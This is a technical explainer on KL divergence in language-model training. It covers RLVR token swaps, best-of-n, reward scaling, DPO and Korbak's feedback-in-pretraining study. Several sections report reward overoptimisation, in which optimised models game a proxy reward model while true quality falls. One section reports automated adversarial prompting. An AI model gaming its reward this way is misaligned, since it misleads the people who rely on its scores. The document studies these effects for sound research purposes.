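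A small divergence can still allow a large relative change in a rare behaviour. This is compatible with Pinsker's inequality, which limits the absolute change in how often something happens. At a divergence of 0.02 nats, a behaviour that occurs in one answer in 10,000 can become about 60 times as common. Average accuracy would hardly move, but the change is serious if the behaviour is revealing passwords.

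On long answers, a few changed tokens can also make a large difference to accuracy. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, examines reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which software checks a model's answers and the model is rewarded for correct ones. The team compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with versions trained using SimpleRL and DAPO, a less constrained recipe. They measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL of each model from an equal mixture of the two and can't exceed 0.69 nats. On answers to AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the divergence was near zero at more than 98% of token positions for SimpleRL and more than 83% for DAPO.

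The team then tested whether the remaining positions mattered. One model generated the answer, but wherever the two models' predictions diverged beyond a threshold, the other model generated the next token and the first continued from there. The token counts below exclude swaps that didn't change the token.

| Model writing the answer | Model supplying the swapped tokens | Tokens changed per answer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
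| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base | SimpleRL | 38 (3.9%) | 8% | over 25% |
| Base | DAPO | 280 (7.8%) | 8% | over 44% |
| SimpleRL | Base | 29 (5%) | 26% | under 8.3% |
| DAPO | Base | 173 (10.1%) | 45% | under 8.5% |

Substituting 38 tokens from the trained model was enough to triple the base model's accuracy, and substituting 29 base-model tokens was enough to erase everything SimpleRL training had added. Most of those base-model tokens were reasonable choices, but they lowered accuracy by changing the rest of the solution. Training usually had not introduced new options either. At the positions with high divergence, the trained model's most probable token was already among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time for DAPO and 90% for SimpleRL.

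These swaps targeted the tokens where the models disagreed most, so random changes to 4% of tokens might not have the same effect. But the experiment shows why a low average KL per token is weak evidence that a model has kept its capability on long reasoning tasks. If the two models differed by 0.1 nats at each of 38 tokens in a 1,000-token answer and nowhere else, the average would be about 0.004 nats per token. The total would be 3.8 nats, which is too large for Pinsker's inequality to give a useful bound.

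Supervised fine-tuning of the same base model shifted many more positions than reinforcement learning did, across the whole answer. The same average KL could therefore come from a few large changes after reinforcement learning or from many small ones after supervised fine-tuning.

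## How much divergence a change in behaviour needs, and how much each method uses

A model that stops producing some kind of output must diverge at least slightly from its base model. The minimum divergence depends on how often the base model produced that output, and is tiny for rare behaviours. Training methods typically cause much more divergence than this minimum, and the amount varies widely between methods.

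### The smallest possible divergence

Suppose a base model produces unwanted output with probability p, and a developer wants a model that never does. Many models would qualify, including one that answers every question with "Hello". *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proves that the one closest to the base model in reverse KL is the base model conditioned on good output. This model gives every unwanted output a probability of zero and divides the probability of every other output by 1 − p, so that the probabilities sum to one.

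The proof is short. Let g be the conditioned base model and q any model that produces only good output. On good outputs, the base model's probability is (1 − p) times g's, so

KL(q‖base) = average over q's outputs of ln( q(x) / ((1 − p) · g(x)) ) = KL(q‖g) − ln(1 − p)

The first term is zero only when q equals g. The minimum is therefore −ln(1 − p), and only the conditioned base model reaches it.

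The same equation splits a measured divergence into two parts. Suppose a base model misbehaves half the time, the tuned model never does, and the reverse KL is 3 nats. Removing the behaviour accounts for 0.69 nats. The other 2.31 nats are the tuned model's divergence from the conditioned base model, and the removal didn't require them.

A developer may settle for a lower rate, ε, instead of zero. The best model then scales all unwanted outputs down by one factor and all other outputs up by another, and the smallest divergences are:

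reverse KL: ε · ln(ε/p) + (1 − ε) · ln( (1 − ε)/(1 − p) )

forward KL: p · ln(p/ε) + (1 − p) · ln( (1 − p)/(1 − ε) )

The rates in this table are illustrations, not measurements.

| Unwanted output from the base model | After training | Smallest reverse KL (nats) | Smallest forward KL (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.41% of outputs | 0.11% | 0.010 | 0.023 |
| 1.41% of outputs | Never | 0.014 | Infinite |
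| 50% of outputs | 5% | 0.49 | 0.83 |
| 50% of outputs | Never | 0.69 | Infinite |
| 30% of lines, in programs of 20 independent lines | Never | 7.1 | Infinite |

Removing a more frequent behaviour requires more divergence, even if training is ideal. In the last row, each line has a 70% chance of being clean, so only about one program in 1,250 is clean throughout. Restricting the model to those programs takes 7.1 nats. This is well above the 2 nats at which Pinsker's inequality stops limiting the change in a test score, even though the ideal model keeps the relative probabilities of all clean programs.

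Removing a behaviour completely makes forward KL infinite, as in the earlier yes/no example. For a behaviour that starts at 1.41%, each further tenfold cut adds about 0.03 nats, without limit. In a toy digit-recognition task, Shenfeld and colleagues looked for the perfectly accurate labels with the smallest forward KL from the base model. Strictly, that minimum is infinite, because the base model gives wrong digits some probability. But as the permitted error rate shrinks towards zero, the model with the smallest forward KL approaches the conditioned base model, as it does for reverse KL.

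The minimum divergence also depends on how the behaviour is spread over prompts. Suppose 10% of prompts are dangerous requests, the base model complies with 99% of those, and it never misbehaves otherwise. The model has to change its answers only on the dangerous prompts, which takes a divergence of ln 100, or 4.6 nats, on each, so the minimum is 0.46 nats averaged over all prompts. Calculating the minimum from the overall rate of 9.9% would give only 0.10 nats.

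Software can sample from the conditioned base model without any training by discarding each unacceptable output and drawing again. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) calls this procedure rewind-and-repeat. If a draw is acceptable with probability w, the procedure takes 1/w draws on average, and its reverse KL is ln(1/w), the logarithm of that average. It takes about 1.01 draws per output for the 1.41% behaviour, 2 for the 50% behaviour, and about 1,250 for the 20-line programs. The paper also gives an unbiased estimate of the reverse KL that requires only the number of draws, M. The estimate is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M − 1), or zero if the first draw was acceptable.

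Generating 1,250 programs for every one kept takes a lot of compute, so developers would rather train a model to write clean ones. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning with a pass/fail reward converges to the model nearest the original in KL divergence among those that always pass, but the proof relies on conditions that neural networks don't generally meet.

### Best-of-n sampling

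In best-of-n sampling, the base model generates n answers, a reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. Papers usually give its reverse KL from the base model as

ln n − (n − 1)/n

If all possible answers are ranked by reward, and u is the share of the base model's probability that lies below a given answer, then u is uniform between 0 and 1 for a single draw. For the highest of n draws, u has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, so the log-ratio between best-of-n and the base model is ln n + (n − 1) · ln u. The average of ln u under best-of-n is −1/n, so the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

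| n | Formula (nats) | Highest possible win rate against the base model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.19 | 67% |
| 10 | 1.40 | 91% |
| 100 | 3.62 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 99.9% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | over 99.99% |

The win rate is how often the reward model scores the best-of-n answer above a single fresh answer from the base model, with ties counting as half a win. Beirami and colleagues prove that it can't exceed n/(n + 1), because the fresh answer has at least a one in n + 1 chance of being the best of all n + 1 answers.

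Beirami and colleagues prove that the KL formula for best-of-n, which researchers had treated as exact for years, is only an upper bound. Their simplest counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. At most, best-of-n always returns the better one, so the true KL never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is close to exact when n² times the probability of the most likely answer is far below 1, as with long free-form answers. It noticeably overstates the KL on questions with a few likely answers. With Gemma 9B, a Google model, it already did so at n = 20 for some such prompts, including "What is the capital of France?"

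Ties in the reward have the same effect. Return to the base model with unwanted output 1.41% of the time, and suppose the reward is 1 for acceptable output and 0 otherwise. With n = 2, an unwanted output gets through only if both draws are unwanted, which happens 0.02% of the time. The formula gives 0.19 nats. The exact value is

0.0002 · ln(0.0002/0.0141) + 0.9998 · ln(0.9998/0.9859) = 0.013 nats

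This is the smallest reverse KL that could achieve the reduction, because best-of-2 chooses at random when both draws are acceptable and so leaves the relative probabilities of acceptable outputs unchanged. If the reward were instead a finely graded toxicity score, best-of-2 would always pick the output with the lower score, even between two harmless recipes. The KL would then be the full 0.19 nats, nearly 15 times as much, and almost all of it would come from choosing between texts that were already acceptable. The definition of the reward can therefore affect the divergence more than the behaviour does.

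Since the formula overstates KL, published comparisons that rely on it make best-of-n look no better than it is, and possibly worse.

### Reward and the square root of KL

In 2022, researchers at Anthropic used reinforcement learning to train assistants with between 13 million and 52 billion parameters, and found that the reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the reverse KL from the starting model. Doubling the gain in reward therefore took about four times the divergence.

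Their explanation starts from a very small change to the model, of size δ. KL is zero when nothing has changed and positive whichever way the model changes, so it has no term proportional to δ and grows as δ². The reward does have a term proportional to δ, because nobody had optimised the starting model for it, so some small changes raise it and others lower it. For small changes, reward therefore grows as the square root of KL.

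The yes/no model from earlier sections behaves this way. The base model outputs "yes" half the time, and the reward is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Raising the probability of "yes" to 0.6 increases the expected reward by 0.1 and requires a divergence of 0.020 nats. Raising it to 0.7 increases the expected reward by 0.2 and requires 0.082 nats, about four times as much.

The researchers guessed that the square-root line might also be a ceiling on reward. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proved that it is, provided that very high rewards are about as rare under the reference model as in a bell curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, give an explicit version for rewards that follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ:

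gain in reward ≤ σ · √(2 · KL)

At a KL divergence of 2 nats, the average reward can rise by at most 2 standard deviations, and at 8 nats by at most 4. Kwa and colleagues showed that heavy-tailed rewards have no such limit.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, replace the ceiling with an exact value. They consider the model that maximises reward minus λ times the reverse KL, where λ is the strength of the KL penalty. This optimal model multiplies each output's base probability by e^(reward/λ) and rescales the results to add up to one. Taking logarithms shows that the reward of any output is λ · ln(tuned/base) plus a constant. Averaging this over the tuned model's outputs, then over the base model's, and subtracting gives

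gain in reward = λ · [ KL(tuned‖base) + KL(base‖tuned) ]

In the yes/no example, the optimal model says "yes" with probability 0.9 when λ is 0.455. The two divergences are 0.37 and 0.51 nats, and multiplying their sum, 0.88, by λ gives the gain of 0.40. Developers can estimate the best possible gain at each KL before training, because they need only samples from the base model and their rewards. In most cases, fewer than 1,000 samples per prompt were enough.

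### Reward overoptimisation

These limits concern the reward that training maximises, which is usually a reward model's imperfect prediction of what people want. Reward overoptimisation happens when the predicted reward keeps rising while the quality people care about falls.

Gao and colleagues measured this in 2022. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT work instead and treated its scores as the true, or "gold", reward. They used this model to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy, using either best-of-n or a reinforcement-learning algorithm called PPO, and tracked the gold reward.

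At first both rewards rose. The proxy reward went on rising, but the gold reward peaked and then fell. With d for the square root of the reverse KL from the starting model, two curves fitted the gold reward well:

best-of-n: R = d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: R = d · (α − β · ln d)

The coefficient α sets how fast the reward rises, and β sets how strongly overoptimisation reduces it. Both depend on the method and the proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL. With invented coefficients of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold reward would peak at 4 nats and return to zero at 16. The reinforcement-learning curve falls more slowly and reaches zero at about 7.4 times the KL of its peak. Its formula can't be right very close to the starting point, where it gives an infinite slope.

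Gao and colleagues found the curves by trial and error rather than deriving them from theory. They chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), but it also predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

One riddle illustrates what goes wrong. The model was asked what is full of holes but still holds water. Out of 10 answers, a 12-million-parameter proxy gave "A sponge" the highest score. Out of 100, the highest-scoring answer was a sentence about a tornado stirring up sharp debris. From the first answer to the second, the proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90 while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. Results for a single question are erratic. Out of 30,000 answers, the one the proxy scored highest was about potholes and had a gold score of 0.55. The smooth curves appear only in averages over many questions.

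Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep scoring longer answers higher after extra length has stopped helping. Under Monteiro Paes and colleagues' formula for the optimal model, if the proxy overrates an answer by 1 point, that answer's probability is multiplied by an extra factor of e^(1/λ), before rescaling. This factor is 2.7 at λ = 1 and 148 at λ = 0.2.

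Larger proxies gave higher gold rewards, and so did proxies trained on more comparisons, though those trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. The size of the language model made less difference. A 6-billion-parameter model gained less from optimisation than the 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL.

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n, both to reach its peak gold reward and to fall from it. In best-of-n, KL grows roughly as ln n, because every answer still comes from the starting model. In reinforcement learning, each update builds on the last, and KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Best-of-n did better at equal KL, but reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold reward.

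Gao and colleagues also varied the strength of a KL penalty. With a stronger penalty, the model stopped moving away from its starting point sooner, but the gold reward at any given KL stayed the same, so the penalty acted like stopping the training early. The stronger penalty also raised the proxy reward at a given KL, which widened the gap between proxy and gold. They warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings. Lambert instead writes that a higher penalty reduces overoptimisation at a given KL. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) shows that the relation between KL and gold reward isn't fixed, though it doesn't settle that disagreement. Its method models which responses the reward model can score reliably, and it avoided overoptimisation at divergences where runs with ordinary KL penalties of several strengths did not.

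The main weakness of the gold-reward design is that it uses one reward model in place of people, and the proxies are smaller models of the same kind that may share its mistakes. The Anthropic researchers got some evidence from human data by splitting their comparisons in half, training a reward model on each half, and optimising against only one. The two models' scores agreed early in training and later separated, with the unused reward model giving the lower score.

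Models past the peak are a poor choice for someone weighing behaviour against capability. They behave worse than the model at the peak and have moved further from the base model, so they can't be on the Pareto frontier.

### Training directly on preferences

Many developers now train language models without a separate reward model. They use direct alignment algorithms, the best known of which is direct preference optimisation (DPO). These algorithms train the model on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other, and a setting controls how far the model may move from its reference. This leaves no proxy reward to exploit, which might seem to rule out overoptimisation.

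Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, also found overoptimisation with DPO and two related algorithms, IPO and SLiC. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven strengths of the KL constraint. In place of a gold reward, they measured how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to one written by a person. As KL divergence increased, this win rate rose and then fell for all three algorithms. Under the looser constraints, models often did best after seeing only a quarter of the training data, and further training increased their divergence and made their summaries worse.

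Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning curve fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in the square root of KL, the shape of the best-of-n curve, fitted about equally well. The evidence that win rates rise and then fall is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular formula.

IPO ended at lower KL than the other two algorithms under the same constraint, and it overoptimised less. The 1-billion-parameter models moved furthest and began to deteriorate almost at once, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

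Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to preference datasets covering so little of the space of possible answers. Suppose there are three possible answers, and the data contain two judgements, one preferring the first answer to the second and one the reverse. Any model that gives those two answers equal probability relative to the reference satisfies the DPO objective. That includes a model that puts nearly all its probability on the third answer, which nobody has rated. Such a model could be very far from the reference without having gained anything.

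### How much divergence the feedback can support

More human feedback should allow a model to move further before its behaviour gets worse, and Aouad and colleagues tested how much further. Their gold reward model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then applied best-of-n with n up to 8,192 on 128 new prompts. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold reward across all values of n.

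Their theory predicts that with M comparisons and a divergence of K nats, the gain grows in proportion to

√( the smaller of ln M and K )

KL limits the gain until it reaches roughly ln M nats. Beyond that point the feedback limits the gain, and further divergence adds nothing or does harm. The prediction for M explained between 97% and 99% of the variation in peak reward when the labels were clean, and about 95% when random noise flipped a third of them. For the smallest proxies, ln M fitted nearly as well as its square root.

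Either way, extra feedback has sharply diminishing returns. Going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(ln M) by only about 25%. These experiments selected or reweighted answers from a fixed pool rather than training a language model, so the useful KL for reinforcement learning may be quite different.

When feedback is collected may matter as well as how much there is. In iterated training, developers collect new comparisons on the current model's answers, retrain the reward model and optimise again. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) reports, again with a simulated gold reward, that overoptimisation shrank from round to round. The improvement levelled off after about three rounds, and overoptimisation never disappeared.

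### Comparing runs and comparing methods

Within one method, KL is a useful measure of how far optimisation has gone. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, KL rose steadily during reinforcement learning, the gold reward varied smoothly with KL, and the reward peaked at nearly the same KL for language models of two sizes. A developer who knows the KL at which the gold reward peaked in earlier runs can use it to decide when to stop the next one.

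The same KL divergence can bring very different gains depending on the method. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared best-of-n, PPO, GRPO and DPO with the theoretical limit on the gain at a given KL. They tested a 7-billion-parameter model on giving safe answers to prompts designed to elicit harmful ones, and a 1-billion-parameter model on summarising Reddit posts. They tried many settings for each training algorithm and reported the best run. At every KL, best-of-n was close to the limit and the other three were well below it.

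That result has three limitations. Near the top of the range, best-of-n had to generate almost 10,000 answers for each one it returned, which is impractical in a product. DPO was trained on preference pairs, not directly on the reward used to score it. The same reward was used for optimisation and evaluation, so the comparison doesn't measure overoptimisation. The result still agrees with Gao and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning uses much more KL than best-of-n for the same gain, and here the researchers could also compare each method with the best achievable result.

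KL may not be a fair basis for comparing even two best-of-n systems, because the usual formula depends on n but not on the quality of the reward. If answers were scored by an arbitrary number computed from their text instead of by a reward model, best-of-100 would still have a KL of about 3.6 nats, but its answers would be no better than the base model's. In a less extreme case, *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracted a penalty from the reward of answers unlike the reward model's usual inputs. Without the penalty, quality rose and then fell as n increased, but with it, quality kept improving over the same range of n, and therefore of KL by the usual formula.

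A KL comparison is therefore most informative between runs that share a method, reward model and set of prompts but differ in something like the length of training.

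## Five training objectives compared on toxicity, personal data and code style

Korbak and colleagues measured how the trade-off between behaviour and capability changes with the training objective and the kind of undesired output. They trained small language models from scratch with five objectives that use feedback on the training text, separately for toxicity, personal data and Python code style. They plotted each model's misalignment score against its forward KL from GPT-3, or from Codex for code. Because these models received feedback during pretraining, they have no base model to compare against, so the relevant comparison is with an ordinarily pretrained model of the same size.

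### Models, data and scorers

Every model had the architecture of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and trained on 3.32 billion tokens, about the compute-optimal amount for that size. The training text for the toxicity and personal data tasks came from 1.95 million documents in the Pile, a public collection, and the text for the code style task came from 1.5 million Python files on GitHub.

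An automatic scorer graded each sentence of prose or line of code:

- Detoxify, a classifier trained mostly on online comments, estimated the probability that a sentence was toxic.
- Scrubadub counted items of personal data per character. It looked for patterns such as email addresses, phone numbers and credit card numbers, and it also used a program that recognises the names of people, places and organisations.
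- pycodestyle counted violations of PEP 8, the Python style guide, per character.

The personal-data scorer counts "Paris" and "Toyota" as personal data, along with home addresses, so a model can score well only by rarely naming anything. The code scorer does not measure whether a program works.

The scorers used in training also graded the finished models' samples. A model could therefore get better scores by learning a scorer's quirks, as happens in reward overoptimisation, and this design wouldn't detect it.

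### How each objective treats bad text

In the formulas below, xᵢ is a sentence or line, π(xᵢ) is its probability given the text before it, and R(xᵢ) is its reward, the misalignment score with the sign reversed. The thresholds and the settings α and β differed between behaviours.

| Objective | What training maximises |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary pretraining | Σ ln π(xᵢ) |
| Filtering | Σ ln π(xᵢ), using only documents whose average reward is above a threshold |
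| Conditional training | Σ ln π(cᵢ, xᵢ), where cᵢ is a token meaning "good" or "bad" |
| Unlikelihood | Σ ln π(xᵢ) over good segments + α · Σ ln(1 − π(token)) over the tokens of bad segments |
| Reward-weighted regression | Σ exp(R(xᵢ)/β) · ln π(xᵢ) |
| Advantage-weighted regression | α · Σ exp((R(xᵢ) − V)/β) · ln π(token) − (1 − α) · Σ (V − R(xᵢ))² |

Filtering discards the worst documents and repeats the rest until the model has processed the full 3.32 billion tokens. For personal data, the cut-off was an average of 0.000286 items per character, or about one per 3,500 characters, so few documents about people, places or companies would pass.

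Conditional training keeps all the text and labels it. For toxicity, a sentence was labeled "bad" if its score exceeded 0.00056, so even a sentence with less than a one-in-a-thousand estimated chance of being toxic could get the label. For the other two tasks, one detected item of personal data or one code style violation was enough.

Korbak's doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), which includes this study, describes conditional training as approximating the distribution of internet text given that it is good. The conditioned base model is constructed the same way, and it removes unwanted output at the smallest possible reverse KL. In principle, then, conditional training targets something close to that model, where unwanted output is whatever the scorer marks as bad.

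Unlikelihood training lowers the probability of every token in a bad segment, including the harmless words in a toxic sentence. The penalty is large only for tokens to which the model assigns a high probability. For a token with probability π, the term ln(1 − π) is −0.69 when π is 0.5 and −0.01 when π is 0.01.

Reward-weighted regression makes the model learn less from bad segments, but often only slightly less with the settings Korbak and colleagues chose. For toxicity, β was 1, so a sentence with a 90% estimated chance of being toxic still counted 41% as much as a harmless one. For personal data, β was 10. A 100-character sentence with two names had a reward of −0.02, so it counted 99.8% as much as a sentence with none. That probably had little effect on how often the model writes names.

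Advantage-weighted regression uses the difference between a segment's reward and V, the reward the model predicts from the text so far. The model learns most from segments whose reward is higher than predicted. The last term in the formula trains the prediction.

Filtering and conditional training differ in the amount of text they judge at once, as well as in their objective. Filtering accepts or rejects whole documents, while conditional training labels much smaller pieces, as Korbak notes in a footnote. One abusive comment can therefore remove an entire useful page from a filtered model's training data. Korbak did not filter smaller pieces because the models would then have needed further changes to generate complete documents.

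### Results by behaviour

Korbak and colleagues give the KL values only in plots, so the table describes them in words. "Lowest" and "largest" compare the five feedback objectives with one another.

| Objective | Toxicity | Personal data | Code style |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conditional training | Lowest score and lowest KL | Lowest score, on the frontier | Second-lowest score, on the frontier |
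| Filtering | Second-lowest score | Second-lowest score, largest KL | Lowest score, largest KL |
| Unlikelihood | Large improvement | Slight improvement | Slight improvement |
| Both regression methods | Slight improvement, significant KL cost | Slight improvement, significant KL cost | Slight improvement, significant KL cost |

The ordinarily pretrained model had a toxicity score of 0.0141, and the conditionally trained model scored 0.0011, which is 92% lower. The scores for conditional training and filtering were still falling when training ended, so more data might have lowered them further.

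Conditional training was the only feedback objective on the Pareto frontier for all three behaviours. How well it did on code style is less clear, because Korbak and colleagues describe that result in two incompatible ways, and the thesis repeats both. In the caption of their main plot, they call conditional training strictly optimal on code style, which would mean it had both the lowest misalignment score and the lowest KL. In the text, they place it on the frontier but report a lower misalignment score for filtering. The text's version is more plausible because it agrees with the ranking of the scores.

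Unlikelihood training worked well on toxicity but made only small gains on personal data and code style, so testing it on just one of these behaviours could mislead a developer about how useful it is. The penalty weight, α, was 0.01 for bad lines of code and 1 for the other two behaviours. This may explain the small gain on code, but it can't explain the small gain on personal data.

These scores are for text the models wrote without a prompt. Korbak and colleagues also had InstructGPT write prompts designed to produce bad output over ten rounds, using successful earlier prompts as examples. Conditional training and filtering were the most robust to these prompts overall. Unlikelihood training was the most robust on toxicity by a wide margin but the least robust on personal data, where it didn't clearly improve on ordinary pretraining.

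Models that were more robust on average weren't always more robust to the worst prompt. On toxicity, the most effective prompt produced an average score of 0.96 from the ordinary model and 0.16 from the conditionally trained one. On personal data, the conditionally trained model did worse, scoring 0.058 against the ordinary model's 0.036, and its worst prompt was a list of email addresses. For every feedback objective, the average score over all prompts kept rising through the tenth round, so none of these models was safe against a persistent attacker.

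### Why the gains can't be compared per nat

The three misalignment scores have different units. The toxicity score is a probability, while the other two count different things per character. Dividing each model's gain by its extra KL therefore doesn't show which behaviour could be removed with the smallest increase in KL.

The conditionally trained models finished at 0.0011 on toxicity and 0.0013 on personal data, but the two scores use different units. The toxicity score is the average estimated probability that a sample is toxic, about one in 900. The personal-data score is the number of names or other personal items per character, about one every 770 characters or roughly one per paragraph. If Korbak and colleagues had counted personal data per thousand characters instead, the gain per nat on that task would have been a thousand times larger for the same models.

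Percentage reductions aren't directly comparable across behaviours, because halving a common behaviour requires more divergence than halving a rare one, even with ideal training. KL is also measured differently for the code models, against a different reference model and on a different kind of text.

The share of unacceptable samples would be a better common measure. Korbak and colleagues plot the share above a threshold for toxicity and code style, but someone has to choose the thresholds, and there is no obvious way to match the severity of misplaced spaces to that of insults. The data therefore support ranking the objectives within each behaviour, and the rankings differ between behaviours. The data don't show that toxicity takes fewer nats to remove than bad code style.

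### KL compared with benchmarks

Korbak and colleagues also tested the prose models on GLUE, a set of language tasks such as judging whether one sentence implies another. They fine-tuned each model separately on eight of the tasks, three times per task, and averaged the scores.

| Pretraining objective | GLUE average, toxicity models | GLUE average, personal-data models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary pretraining | 72.1 | 72.1 |
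| Conditional training | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| Advantage-weighted regression | 66.0 | 72.7 |
| Reward-weighted regression | 58.2 | 70.1 |

A randomly initialised network with no pretraining scored 53.4, so the reward-weighted toxicity model kept only about a quarter of the benefit of ordinary pretraining. Differences of less than a point are too small to interpret, because most of these averages have standard deviations between 0.4 and 0.9. Korbak and colleagues tuned the GLUE settings on the toxicity model with ordinary pretraining and reused them for the other models, which may slightly favour that method.

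For the toxicity models, KL and GLUE gave broadly similar results. On both measures, conditional training did best among the feedback objectives, and the two regression methods did badly. Results were similar on LAMBADA, which tests how well a model predicts a passage's last word. Conditional training was slightly more accurate than ordinary pretraining, and unlikelihood training had very low accuracy.

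The batch size may explain part of the regression methods' poor results on toxicity. Korbak and colleagues tuned it separately for each objective, and for toxicity both regression methods used batches of 1,024 while every other objective used 64. With the same number of tokens, those two models received one-sixteenth as many parameter updates. For personal data, all the objectives used batches of 64, and the advantage-weighted model scored 72.7. The reward weights also suggest that batch size played a part, because most sentences are harmless and get almost full weight, which keeps the objective quite close to ordinary pretraining. The score of 58.2 is therefore weak evidence of how much reward weighting itself harms the model.

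Among the personal-data models, filtering had the largest KL of the five, yet its GLUE average is within a point of ordinary pretraining's, as are all the others except reward-weighted regression's. The breadth of the scorer may explain why. Suppose a model gives every name a tenth of the probability that an ordinary model would. Each name in GPT-3's text then adds 2.3 nats to the KL, so two names in a 64-token sample add 4.6, even if the model predicts everything else equally well. GLUE doesn't require a model to produce names, so it wouldn't detect this change. The model would still be less useful, for example when a user asks who wrote *Hamlet*.

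For code, a developer would choose a different objective depending on whether they relied on KL or HumanEval. Conditional training looked best on KL, but filtering and both regression methods matched or beat it on HumanEval, where unlikelihood training scored lowest.

### Feedback during pretraining or only afterwards

Developers usually add feedback after ordinary pretraining. To test this order, Korbak and colleagues took such models after 50% or 90% of the training data and fine-tuned them with each of the five objectives. The 50% models trained for another 1.66 billion tokens and the 90% models for about 330 million. On all three behaviours, none of the fine-tuned models had a misalignment score as low as that of the model given conditional training from the start.

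On personal data, conditional pretraining scored 0.0013. The best fine-tuning scores were 0.0018 for the longer run and 0.0023 for the shorter one. Korbak and colleagues say the 0.0023 came from fine-tuning on "3.3B tokens", but that would be the whole training budget in their stated set-up, so they almost certainly mean 330 million. The 3.3B figure also appears in the thesis.

They also plotted KL from GPT-3 against misalignment for the longer fine-tuning runs. Conditional training worked well here too, but the ordinary model had never seen the "good" and "bad" tokens, and adding them made both behaviour and capability noticeably worse for the first 100 million tokens of fine-tuning. That is nearly a third of the shorter run, so learning the two new tokens may explain part of that run's disadvantage.

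The comparison also varies the amount of feedback along with its timing. The fine-tuned models received feedback on half or a tenth as many tokens as the pretrained ones, and Korbak and colleagues conclude that alignment depends closely on the amount of feedback. Even a tenth is more than the 0.1% to 1.6% of the training budget used in the fine-tuning work they cite. They also tried reinforcement learning with a KL penalty but left it out because its results weren't competitive with supervised fine-tuning. The study therefore provides little evidence about how its objectives compare with a well-tuned version of that method, which many developers use.

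### Who loses when developers remove toxicity

Two studies from 2021 looked at which text a detoxified model gets worse at predicting. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on C4, a large collection of web pages. They first removed documents that Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier, scored above a cut-off. The strictest cut-off left 22% of the documents. The resulting model predicted text about as well as an unfiltered 417-million-parameter model, and its accuracy on LAMBADA fell from 50.1% to 34.9%.

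They measured the change in loss, the average negative log-probability per token. On fixed text, a rise in loss equals the rise in per-token KL divergence from the source of the text to the model. The loss rose by 0.17 nats on the documents least likely to be toxic and by 0.90 nats on those most likely to be. The larger rise is mostly the intended effect of the filtering. The smaller one is a side effect, and it adds up to about 11 nats over 64 tokens. An average over both kinds of document would hide the difference. But human raters saw little change in the samples, with grammar, comprehensibility and consistency with the prompt each differing from the unfiltered model by 4% or less.

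Filtering increased loss more on text associated with some demographic groups than others. The unfiltered model predicted Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412, but filtering widened the gap, leaving predictions worse for the sentences about women. Among ethnic groups, text about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss before filtering and the largest increase after it. Loss also increased more on tweets in African-American English than on tweets in White-aligned English, which the unfiltered model already predicted better.

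Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found the same pattern without retraining from scratch. They detoxified GPT-2 medium by fine-tuning it on harmless comments and by several methods that steer or filter its output. With one steering method, perplexity (the exponential of the loss) on non-toxic tweets in White-aligned English rose by a factor of 2.1, which is a rise in loss of 0.74 nats per token. On tweets containing minority identity terms such as "gay" or "Muslim", it rose by a factor of 4.3, or 1.46 nats. With another method, perplexity on African-American English went from about 3 times that on White-aligned English to almost 400 times. Some of the overall rise probably came from training on comments and testing on tweets, but that wouldn't explain why stronger detoxification widened the gap.

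Xu and colleagues trace the harm to the labelled data. People who label comments often misjudge African-American English as toxic, and many toxic comments target minorities, so their names appear more often in abusive text than elsewhere. A classifier trained on these labels treats the dialect and the names as signs of toxicity. Xu and colleagues expected models that use control tokens to show the same bias. Korbak and colleagues did not break down their KL results by dialect or group, so their results do not test this prediction.

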